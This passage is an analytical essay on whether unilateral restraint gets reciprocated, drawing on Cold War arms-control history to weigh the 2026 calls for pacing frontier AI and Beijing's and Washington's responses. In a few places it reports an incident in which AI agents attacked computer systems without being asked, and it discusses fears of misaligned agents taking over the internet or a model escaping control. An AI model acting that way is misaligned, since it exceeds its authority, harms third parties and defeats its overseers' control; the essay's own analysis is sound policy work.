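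Each side could detect the other's large atmospheric explosions from fallout and pressure waves. Small underground tests were much harder to detect, and preparations could stay secret. The United States conducted an underground test two weeks after the Soviet Union resumed testing, but didn't begin a new atmospheric series until April 1962. Kennedy described part of the difficulty that March when he said that a free society can't keep its best scientists working on an experiment that may never happen, or hold large laboratories on standby for years. An AI company that paused but tried to stay ready to restart could have the same trouble keeping its researchers.

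The Soviet Union also had more to gain by breaking the moratorium, because the United States had carried out more than twice as many nuclear tests before it began. Kennedy said the experience had taught him never to offer an uninspected moratorium again.

Fifteen months later he offered something close to one when he announced, in a speech at American University on 10 June 1963, that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states didn't. The United States gave up little, since its latest atmospheric series had ended in November and it could continue testing underground. It also didn't need inspectors to check for Soviet atmospheric tests, because it could detect them from outside the Soviet Union. Five days after the speech Khrushchev halted production of strategic bombers, according to an account in the Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), and within ten days the two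 governments had agreed on a hotline. On 5 August they and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests because the three governments couldn't agree on inspections.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called these exchanges "the Kennedy experiment". They look like a success for Charles Osgood's method of small conciliatory steps, but it is unclear whether Kennedy was following it. Matthew Bunn, in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), says that Kennedy knew Osgood's book. But according to the Clinton St. Quarterly, Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, hadn't heard of the method until many years later and said that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech.

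Khrushchev's own wishes matter more for interpreting the episode. American University's *JFK's AU Speech* (2013) recounts that, months before the speech, he had written to Kennedy that the time had come to end nuclear tests "once and for all". Both men had also just been through the Cuban missile crisis. The episode is therefore good evidence that a gesture can start cooperation that both sides already want, but much weaker evidence that it can make an unwilling rival want to cooperate.

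Etzioni thought the exchanges stalled in the autumn partly because they had worked too well. The Soviet Union began to propose steps of its own, West Germany objected, and an American election was approaching. Washington feared losing control of the process. Bunn, whose account is more favourable, counts matching cuts in the production of nuclear material, in defence budgets and in troops in Central Europe among the exchanges of the time, and says that Etzioni missed further initiatives under Lyndon Johnson. Testing moved underground, and both superpowers carried out most of their tests after signing the treaty.

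Most earlier gestures had achieved nothing. *An Analysis of the Cold War Mentality* (1961) blamed both governments for using them as propaganda, not announcing them in advance and not saying what response they wanted. Kennedy avoided the last mistake by setting a simple condition, and everyone could see whether the Soviet Union met it.

### Biological weapons

Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969 and toxins three months later. The army destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. The United States gave up little, because it had nuclear weapons and its officials doubted that germs would be much use in battle. A general ban might also deny a cheap weapon to weaker states. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons but provided for no routine inspections.

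The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of institutes with a civilian cover, and the programme as a whole eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992.

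Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had thought Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was a cover for secret work. They had some grounds for suspicion. The Americans had kept a defensive programme, which uses many of the same methods as an offensive one, and in 1975 Senate investigators revealed that the CIA had kept a small stock of shellfish toxin despite Nixon's order. But Alibek joined the Soviet programme only in 1975, so his memoir is better evidence of what its scientists told one another than of what the Soviet leadership believed when it approved the programme's expansion.

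American deception may have added to the disbelief. David Wise's *Cassidy's Run* (2000) describes how the FBI used a double agent in the 1960s, the army sergeant Joseph Cassidy, to convince Soviet intelligence that the United States had developed a nerve gas it had failed to make. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff claimed the same year that another operation had led Moscow to believe in a secret American biological programme. If Garthoff was right, that operation was undermining a signal that another part of the American government was sending.

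The claim about biological weapons has much less support than the one about nerve gas, and it probably can't explain the Soviet programme by itself. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. The Soviet biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov also pushed hard for the expansion, arguing that the country was falling behind in molecular biology and that the military should pay for it to catch up. Even if Soviet leaders had believed Nixon completely, they might still have seen a chance to gain an advantage that nobody could detect.

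In December 1991 Alibek toured American sites with an official Soviet delegation and concluded that the United States really had stopped its biological weapons programme. According to his memoir, the delegation's report was supposed to find the opposite. An organisation that exists because a rival is thought to be cheating has little reason to report that the rival is complying. An AI laboratory or ministry whose budget depends on the race might be similarly reluctant to report that a rival has paused.

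### The nuclear cuts of 1991

On 27 September 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical ones from its surface ships and attack submarines. He also took strategic bombers off alert and invited Moscow to take similar steps. Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar steps eight days later and added a one-year halt to nuclear testing. The treaty on long-range weapons that the two had signed that July had taken nine years to negotiate.

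The speed owed a lot to circumstances. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved, so the United States had little use for nuclear artillery in Germany. A failed coup in August had raised fears that Moscow might lose control of warheads scattered across the Soviet republics. Gorbachev shared that worry and needed to save money. Each government wanted to be rid of many of the weapons whatever the other did, which makes the case closer to the game of Harmony than to a stag hunt. The American announcement gave Gorbachev political cover, but he had no strong wish to race before it.

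Neither side could verify the other's cuts. Estimates of the Soviet tactical stockpile ranged from about 12,000 warheads to more than 21,000, so outsiders didn't know how many there were before the reductions. In 2004 an American official complained that Russia had still not fully kept its promises. The United States did not reverse its own cuts, because their value had never depended much on Russian compliance.

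### Battleships and cruisers

At the opening of the Washington naval conference in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, offered to scrap 30 battleships and battlecruisers, half of them unfinished. He then named the British and Japanese ships he wanted scrapped in return. The treaty of February 1922 halted most construction of such ships for ten years. It fixed the tonnage of the American, British and Japanese battle fleets in the ratio 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy.

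The United States gave up the chance to have the world's largest battle fleet, though Congress was already reluctant to pay for it. Japan accepted a battle fleet 60% the size of the American or British one, but its navy had been taking nearly a third of the national budget. American negotiators also had an unusual advantage in judging what Japan wanted, because their codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams and knew that Japan would settle for 60% of the American tonnage even while it demanded 70%.

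The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no inspections, but battleships took years to build in shipyards that foreign attachés could watch. The treaty limited cruisers far less, allowing any number of them up to 10,000 tons each with guns of up to 8 inches. Navies built cruisers right up to those limits, so the intended maximum became the standard. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to stop this. The London treaty of 1930 capped cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but it angered a faction in the Japanese navy that already resented the lower battleship ratio Japan had accepted in 1922. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

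Some Japanese cruisers were also about a tenth heavier than the treaty allowed. Foreign navies could count the ships much more easily than weigh them. Governments that capped the size of AI training runs might face both problems. Developers would put more effort into whatever the cap left out, such as better algorithms, and rivals would find it easier to count data centres than to measure what ran inside them.

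### Did the superpowers reciprocate?

Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's defense secretary, gave Congress a pessimistic view of Soviet behaviour in 1979: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." *Unilateral Initiatives* takes the opposite view, that each superpower armed in response to the other and that the arms race was itself a series of unilateral steps. If so, a rival might also respond to unilateral steps toward restraint.

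A model by Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who studied war, shows that both could be partly right. Let *x* be the American level of arms and *y* the Soviet level. The Soviet level changes each year by

*lx* + *h* − *by*,

where *l* is the strength of the Soviet reaction to American arms, *h* is the drive to arm for other reasons, and *b* is the restraining effect of the cost. Suppose that *x* is 100, *y* is 40, *l* is 0.1, *h* is 2 and *b* is 0.2. The Soviet Union then adds 10 + 2 − 8, or 4 units, in a year. If the Americans cut their arms from 100 to 90, it adds 3. The level at which it would stop building falls from 60 to 55. The Soviet Union has responded to the cut, but an American official would see only that it was still building.

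Brown's remark would therefore fit a follower that is still catching up, whether or not it reciprocates. An American laboratory that slowed down and saw its Chinese competitors continue to advance could make the same mistake. To avoid it, the laboratory would need to compare their progress with the progress they would have made without the slowdown, which is far harder to observe.

Statistical studies of military spending have found little reciprocity. Thomas Cusack and Michael Ward (1981) compared American, Soviet and Chinese spending and found that domestic politics and economics explained each country's spending better than its rivals' budgets did. The data were poor, though, since Western analysts had to estimate Soviet spending. In 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet weapons purchases had hardly grown since 1976. On those figures, Soviet procurement was already levelling off when Brown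 spoke, although economic trouble is a likelier reason than American restraint.

Studies of diplomacy are more encouraging. In *Three-Way Street* (1990), Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman analysed four decades of recorded actions among the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and found that governments tended to return both cooperation and hostility. The two sets of results are compatible, because a government can answer a speech within days, while a missile programme has contracts, factories and supporters that keep it going for years. For AI, this suggests that an early response would appear in official statements, safety talks or delayed releases. Data centres already under construction will probably go ahead either way.

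### Playing out an AI race

No AI power has yet carried out a long, verified slowdown, so researchers have also used crisis exercises. The best documented is *Intelligence Rising*. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues drew lessons from 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams usually play two governments and two technology companies. In each two-year turn, a team takes up to two policy actions and divides its research effort between capabilities and safety. Teams commit to their choices before learning what the others chose, and they can keep their actions secret. If a team deploys the most advanced AI, a dice roll helps decide whether it is safe.

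Players agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly in only a few games. The facilitator could then ask each team privately whether it would comply or cheat. How easy it was to cheat depended on how much effort players had put into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Facilitators explicitly offered almost every team about to deploy the option of waiting because of safety concerns, and no team took it.

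These results are discouraging, especially since at least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked, or were training to work, in AI or AI governance. But they don't measure how often governments would cheat. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it, resolved the players' actions and wrote up their own impressions. They filled in a record form for only 17 games. Most players were from Europe or the United States, so the Chinese government in the game usually reflected Western ideas of how it would act. The teams also had victory conditions and faced no real losses if a catastrophe occurred in the game.

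Another problem is that players know the game will end that day, so a team that cheats in the last turn has no retaliation to fear. A real race may have no known last turn, although a government that expected superintelligence to settle everything might act as if it did. This fits Abraham and colleagues' finding that restraint is easier to sustain while AGI seems far off.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that building up conventional military power was less destabilising than building up cyber power, possibly because conventional buildups happened in public while cyber buildups were often secret.

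*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of RAND's "Two Moonshots" exercise, in which a simulated US national security adviser led participants through an AGI crisis. Players who believed that going first would bring an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, as the race models predict. But the exercise is about how American officials might react, so it can't show how Beijing would read their restraint.

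In a Taiwan crisis game described in the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a team playing China faced one American national security council run by people and another run by AI. The team backed down against the human council, which seemed more willing to act aggressively. It attacked the islands of Kinmen and Matsu when facing the AI council, which had signalled that it wanted to minimise confrontation. This seems to fit the deterrence model, in which restraint encourages an ambitious rival. However, the comparison involved very few plays, and the members of the China team were Americans, who may have attributed their own way of thinking to Beijing.

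### What carries over to AI

The historical cases differ from AI in ways that affect how a rival would respond to a slowdown:

| Activity | What outsiders could see | Effect of restraint on income or budgets | Who else mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric nuclear tests | Explosions and fallout, from thousands of miles away | Small saving | France, then China |
| Biological weapons | Very little | Small saving | Any state with good laboratories |
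| Tactical nuclear weapons | Some withdrawals, but not the destruction of warheads | Saving | Few others |
| Battleships | Hulls under construction for years | Large saving | Five naval powers |
| Frontier AI | Data centres and released models, but little of the research | Large loss of revenue | Many companies, several states |

Some parts of frontier AI development are as visible as a battleship, and others are as hidden as work in a biological laboratory. The largest training runs need buildings and power supplies that satellites can find, while a better algorithm may exist only in a few researchers' files. Even a developer's own government may know little. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) found that governments in crisis exercises depended on what the developer chose to share. A foreign government would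 usually know even less. The testing treaty is therefore a good precedent for limits on what rivals can detect from outside, but a poor one for a general promise to slow research.

A larger difference is that all four military cases saved the restraining government money, and treasuries were often among the strongest supporters of cuts. An AI pause would cost the big American technology companies sales they need to cover their enormous spending, and might leave them unable to recover some of that investment. This expense could make restraint more convincing, since an insincere leader would be reluctant to bear it. It also makes restraint rarer and gives the leader's companies a strong reason to lobby for the pause to end early.

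AI also differs from earlier weapons in how much a state gains by getting further ahead. Stafford and Trager (2022) observe in their draft paper *The IAEA Solution* that another ship matters less to a navy that already has a hundred, and that a state able to destroy its enemy gains little from being able to do it twice. They expect AI to offer much more to whoever keeps developing it, because research has immediate commercial uses and might at some point produce a system that rapidly improves itself. Bush and Gorbachev were giving up weapons that had become nearly useless to them, whereas an AI power would be giving up something it expected to become more useful every month.

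Third parties can more easily ruin a pause between two leaders if those third parties are close behind. France and China never signed the 1963 treaty and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The superpowers could tolerate this because their arsenals were so much larger. An American AI laboratory that pauses has domestic competitors that may be only weeks or months behind, and a promise from Beijing would not restrain them.

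A broken promise is more dangerous when the technology moves quickly. Countries had years of warning before a rival's new battleships were ready. The United States took nearly eight months to answer the Soviet tests of 1961 with its own atmospheric tests, but it had enough bombs to deter an attack in the meantime. Kyle Chan put the American lead in AI at several months or more, so a delay that long could use up most of it.

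The choice of cases also biases the evidence. People remember the Kennedy experiment because the Soviet Union responded, and far fewer remember the gestures that nobody answered. To use invented numbers, suppose that rivals reciprocate 20 of every 100 unilateral gestures, and that historians write about 90% of those but only 10% of the rest. The books would then contain 18 successes and 8 failures, an apparent success rate of 69% instead of 20%. Some failures become famous too, above all the appeasement of Hitler, but we can't infer how often restraint works from a handful of well-known cases.

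Gorbachev's first nuclear test moratorium shows that restraint can be credible and still go unmatched. He stopped all Soviet tests in August 1985 and repeatedly extended the halt. In the summer of 1986 he let American scientists from a private environmental group set up seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site. The Reagan administration had good evidence that the Soviet Union had stopped, but it kept testing in Nevada throughout because it wanted to develop new warheads and check the reliability of old ones. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

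## How Beijing and Washington read the 2026 calls for a slowdown

The Americans who called for an AI slowdown in 2026 mostly proposed rules under which everyone would slow down together, whereas Gorbachev had stopped nuclear testing first and then waited for Washington to join him. Beijing therefore had to judge a proposal before it had much restraint to observe.

### From a petition to an essay

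One event behind the calls was the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a large group of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. On 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies published a petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research. An early version had 1,171 signatures. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported 1,324 on 2 August and listed Dario Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, among the signatories.

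Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so the signatories wanted a way to slow down later. Signing did not commit anyone to do so. According to Fortune (2026), the tools for a slowdown would have to verify that it was happening and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he had signed because the statement helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might become necessary. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A public list of more than a thousand names from competing companies probably made American laboratories more confident that their rivals also saw the danger, which makes restraint easier in a stag hunt. It gave Beijing much less assurance, because the request went to Washington and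 no government had signed.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked to White House officials about the need to slow down. OpenAI's involvement makes the petition more than an employee protest and better evidence of what the company's management wanted, but it also gives a suspicious reader a reason to look for a commercial motive.

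Amodei's own proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), followed on 12 September and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was that a group of agents as misaligned as the one in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He feared that in 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the internet.

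The pacing Amodei proposed would also give outside evaluators time to confirm that models were safe. His plan had three steps. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its competitors did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law made such agreements difficult. Third, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that was possible and verifiable.

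Amodei also explained why he hadn't supported earlier calls for a pause. He wrote that models in 2023 were too weak for anyone to learn much from studying them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable answer to the suspicion that he discovered the danger only once his company was ahead, although his timing fits both explanations.

The heads of competing laboratories were, unusually, publicly asking for roughly the same thing. Elon Musk replied within hours that "Dario is right", and Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave a narrower endorsement, supporting stricter safety standards.

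### A slowdown that keeps the lead

The essay also set out a policy towards China, which Bauschard quotes and criticises. Amodei argued that the democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more, the Chinese projects could pull ahead. Those projects would run alignment risks that American companies were trying to avoid, he wrote, and even if they succeeded, China could dominate the democracies militarily.

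Amodei asked Washington to protect America's lead by not selling China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) adds that he wanted Washington to act against smuggling and against Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. He also wanted to curb distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a reprinted Global Times report, highlights his prediction that these measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

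Suppose that American companies are six months ahead. Under Amodei's rule, they can give up at most six months. If the controls add another six months to the lead, the companies can give up twelve, or give up six and keep their original lead. To an American who worries about China, the controls let the companies be cautious without falling behind. In Beijing, the same arithmetic looks like a plan to make an American slowdown possible by forcing one on China.

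Bauschard thinks the argument contradicts itself, because Amodei warns that AI may escape human control but treats it as an obedient weapon when he discusses China. The charge is weaker than it looks, because Amodei feared one outcome if Chinese developers failed to control their AI and another if they succeeded, and he could fear both without believing that both would happen. Bauschard makes a stronger point when he asks how China would respond to an overwhelming American lead. He cites a 2025 warning that Chinese leaders who thought American companies were close to AGI might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American projects before the advantage became permanent.

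Chinese readers already had a low opinion of Anthropic. In May, the month Trump and Xi met in Beijing, the company had published a policy paper urging America not to squander its advantage or make it easier for China to catch up. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed" because it recommended tougher measures when it could have recommended dialogue. Amodei didn't soften the position later. Shultz (2026) noted in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* that Amodei had told CBS News he had "a hawkish position on China". In November, Amodei again proposed coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

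### What Chinese ministries and commentators said

The Foreign Ministry's response was fairly mild. Asked on 14 September about Amodei's essay, spokesman Guo Jiakun said that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance and serve nobody's interest (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). In this exchange, he objected to the treatment of China but didn't address whether Amodei's fear of AI was real.

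A harsher remark from the Commerce Ministry was a response to American security agencies, which had accused Chinese developers of distilling American models through "aggressive, malicious" efforts. On 9 September, three days before the essay appeared, the ministry called the accusations groundless and further proof that America was pursuing technological hegemony. Stan later presented nearly the same words as the ministry's verdict on the essay, probably by mistake. Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) gives the original context and includes a more conciliatory part of the statement. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, but said China was willing to hold "constructive and professional discussions" with the United States.

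State media went further than either ministry. In an editorial on 13 September, the Global Times, a nationalist tabloid owned by the Communist Party's main newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) quotes the editorial's less predictable warning that excluding China from AI innovation would increase the "risks of loss of control". The newspaper was using the safety argument to oppose the export controls, so the phrase is weak evidence that its editors fear runaway AI, though it does show that they considered the argument respectable enough to use.

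*How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), published by China's Global Times, acknowledged legitimate safety concerns but argued that the executives were after market dominance. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the newspaper that the front-runners were trying to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers. Liu Dian of Fudan University said this could happen without explicit discrimination, because established companies can absorb the cost of safety tests and audits, while later entrants and smaller companies would struggle to do so.

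The newspaper compared the companies' statements with their spending. Reuters had reported that Anthropic was preparing to raise $100 billion from a stock-market listing, and the essay appeared the day after the plans became known. Anthropic had also agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years and about $1.25 billion a month on computing power from SpaceX.

The call may still have been sincere despite these commitments. Anthropic made the Amazon and SpaceX deals in April and May, before the incident and the acceleration that Amodei said had changed his mind. His version of pacing also allows training to continue, and the company needs computing power to serve its customers and study its models. But an outsider can't tell how the chips will be used, and a company that wanted to race would have bought them too.

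Other commentators pointed to financial motives or doubted that any slowdown would happen. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said that describing AI as decisive for national security turns an AI company into "strategic infrastructure", which raises its valuation. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua told Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, that no company would actually slow down, because each wanted the others to slow down while it kept going. Ma treated this prisoner's dilemma as a reason to disbelieve the companies, whereas the petition's signatories had given much the same pressure as their reason for wanting an agreement.

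Li Yuhua voiced the most elaborate suspicion in a commentary that first appeared on the messaging service WeChat and was republished by the Chinese business site Huxiu as *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (2026). The title describes another American "Hongmen banquet" for China, a reference to a feast in 206 BC at which the host's adviser planned to have the guest killed. Li argues that if China accepts the invitation to slow down, American model tests and systems for monitoring computing power could become the international standard and limit how far China can catch up. If it declines, others will accuse it of refusing responsibility for global safety.

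Li's argument holds even if Amodei is sincere, because a sincere proposal could still leave China with the same two bad choices. Better proof of sincerity therefore wouldn't remove the objection. China would need a share in writing the rules, or limits that allowed it to narrow the gap.

### Voices that are hard to find

Nobody in the Chinese coverage accepts the essay simply as a sign of good faith, and nobody openly welcomes an American slowdown as China's chance to get ahead. Liu Shaoshan comes closest to accepting the essay's good faith. He questioned the motive but said that people should take the long-term risks seriously.

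Two commentators came close to describing a slowdown as an opportunity for China. Li wrote that a few months' delay by the leading companies would give Musk's company xAI a real chance to catch up. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), Xin Qiang, a specialist on America at Fudan University, said American policymakers worry that China would catch up faster if the United States slowed down. He called this a narrow way of looking at AI but didn't say the worry was wrong.

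The silence is weak evidence about what Chinese strategists think. A planner who expected to gain from an American pause would have good reason not to say so in a newspaper that Americans read. Denouncing the essay as containment also puts pressure on Washington over chips, so it is useful whatever the critic believes. And the Global Times chose whom to quote. Its reports rely on academics and industry analysts, none of them from DeepSeek, Alibaba or another company building leading Chinese models.

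The same reports rely heavily on American sceptics, so Chinese editors hardly need to argue that the proposal is self-serving. The People's Daily version cites the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who wrote that Amodei was making the case for concentrating technological and economic power in Anthropic.

### Whether Chinese leaders fear losing control

A rival will more easily believe in a slowdown if it shares the fear behind it. Chinese leaders have shown some concern. Castillo and Chan report that the head of the Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. But Chinese uses the same word for safety and security, and a minister responsible for counter-espionage may have been thinking of leaks and subversion as much as AI escaping human control.

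Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that Americans immediately fit each safety incident and mathematical breakthrough into a story about whether AGI is close, while China's political leaders look at the same evidence without that conclusion in mind. Sheehan didn't think this made the American safety researchers wrong. But because of this difference, the Hugging Face incident, which Amodei treated as a warning of worse to come, could have looked in Beijing like one company's security failure.

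Chinese and American ideas about how AGI will arrive also differ. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that Chinese researchers tend to expect it to emerge slowly, through robots and feedback from the physical world, while Americans are more likely to imagine software rapidly improving itself. Someone who expects AGI to emerge slowly will find it hard to believe that a danger is 6 to 12 months away, and will look for another reason why an executive would announce it. This difference may be shrinking, since Thompson notes that Chinese researchers are publishing more papers on AI that could manage its own self-improvement.

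Even a government that accepted the danger would need to know what it was being offered. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked Castillo and Chan, if America wants China's cooperation on frontier safety while restricting its access to frontier computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use the threat of "throttling" to obtain a mutual deal. Such pressure gives China a reason to agree only if agreeing would end it, but Amodei proposed keeping the export controls in place while coordinating.

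### How Washington answered

On 13 September, the day after the essay appeared, reporters asked Trump whether the industry should slow down. He replied that America was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins". He said "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated fears, but accepted that some guardrails were needed.

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, also wanted guardrails but said Congress wouldn't lead on regulating AI safety. Two days later he said that America couldn't have a moratorium without losing its edge to China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wanted laboratories to answer for what they created but also stressed staying ahead. None of these men needed to think Amodei was insincere, because they expected a slowdown to give China an opportunity whatever the intentions of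 the people proposing it.

Amodei shared much of this view. He told CBS that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries didn't slow down, and in the essay he explicitly agreed with Bessent about the danger of a Chinese lead. But Trump wanted to keep America's lead, while Amodei was willing to give up some of it for safety as long as America stayed in front. The Chinese experts in Qi's report concluded that both positions came from the same wish to contain China. They were right about the shared premise, but the difference matters to a rival because only Amodei was offering to slow down.

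David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's chief adviser on AI, called the proposal regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the rules written to suit itself. According to Li's commentary, Sacks argued that OpenAI and Anthropic already formed a duopoly and that companies frightened of their own unreleased models could simply slow down. He saw no reason to suspend competition law so that they could form a cartel.

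Sacks's challenge is a fair test of how much a company will sacrifice, but failing it doesn't prove bad faith. A company in a stag hunt, sincerely willing to slow down if its rivals do, would ask for an agreement that binds everyone, and so would a company trying to form a cartel. Observers can therefore learn very little about a company's motives from the request and have to judge by the details of the agreement. A cartel would want limits that kept newcomers out and would resist outside access to its own laboratories.

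In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that an unregulated commercial race was likely to end badly, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and doubted that the industry should be allowed to police itself. This objection applies even if Amodei is sincere. A government could meet it by setting the pace itself, but in September the American government showed little interest in doing so.

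### What the two governments agreed

Diplomacy on AI was already under way when the essay appeared. In its 9 September statement, the Commerce Ministry mentioned that the two presidents had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue. Officials planned to discuss frontier AI risks in mid-September, before Xi's state visit to the United States on 24 September. After that summit, the US announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Amodei welcomed the reporting channel in a footnote to his November essay.

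Neither measure slows AI development, but a hotline could help with one problem of interpretation. If an American model escaped its developer's control and attacked Chinese computers, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether the attack was accidental or deliberate, and an early call from Washington might affect that judgment. The two governments could both want a hotline even if they disagreed completely about the race.

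Days after the summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety. Chinese officials therefore had his administration's agreement to talk, but he had publicly dismissed much of what they could discuss.

The two leaders returned to the subject in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America's November report.

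An unwritten understanding can still affect behaviour, as the nuclear testing moratorium of 1958 did for almost three years. But that moratorium was easier to interpret, because everyone knew what a nuclear test was. The word "involved" could describe an officer who chooses each target or one who approves a list drawn up by a machine, and without a text neither side can say what would count as a breach. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its published account of the meeting. The Shenzhen agreement, as Bessent describes it, covers far more military activity but is less well documented.

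The public record of both meetings also contains nothing about limiting the speed of AI development. The meetings produced talks about risk, a way to report accidents and a statement of principle about human control. Neither country had agreed to pacing, and the record gives little evidence of whether either would.

### The proposal as a signal

Some parts of the September proposal, and of the conduct around it, were much costlier signals than others:

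| Part | What an insincere company would lose by copying it |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside Anthropic | Some of its ability to race in secret |
| Common limits for companies in democracies | Little until the limits exist |
| Coordination with China | Nothing until both governments agree |
| Tighter chip controls on China | Nothing, and it would gain protection from competitors |
| OpenAI's decision not to list its shares in 2026 | Possibly a large source of money |

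Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators was the best signal in the plan, because the company made it without waiting for anyone else and a company with hidden projects would find it awkward to let evaluators in. But the promise was to allow inspection, which a laboratory can do while still working at full speed. Amodei also named METR, an American nonprofit, as an example of a suitable evaluator, which would do little to reassure Beijing.

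Altman announced on the day of the essay that OpenAI would delay its listing, and gave safety work as an important reason. Delaying a listing can be a real sacrifice for a company that needs enormous amounts of capital. The decision fits Altman's account, but it also fits the less flattering one Li suggested, that public investors would have looked harder at OpenAI's losses.

Investors apparently took the calls seriously enough to see at least some chance that spending would slow, since shares in chip and AI infrastructure companies fell. Fear of regulation could also have caused part of the fall. Most of the losses fell on shareholders in other companies, so they aren't evidence of what Anthropic itself was prepared to give up.

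The request for tighter export controls makes the call for pacing less reassuring to a rival. Suppose the call alone tripled the odds that the leader is trustworthy, like the pause in the earlier example, raising the rival's trust from 50% to 75%. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that 40% of trustworthy leaders and 80% of untrustworthy ones would ask for tighter controls on the rival, whether or not they had called for pacing. The request then halves the odds. Together, the call and the request multiply the odds by 1.5, which leaves trust at 60%, below the two-thirds needed in the stag hunt.

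Amodei may have had little choice but to include protecting the lead in his proposal, because a slowdown without it would probably have had no chance in Washington, which refused even his version. The passages that might have reassured Trump and Johnson were the ones that Chinese newspapers quoted. Writing a separate document for each government wouldn't have solved the problem either, because each government reads what the other is told.

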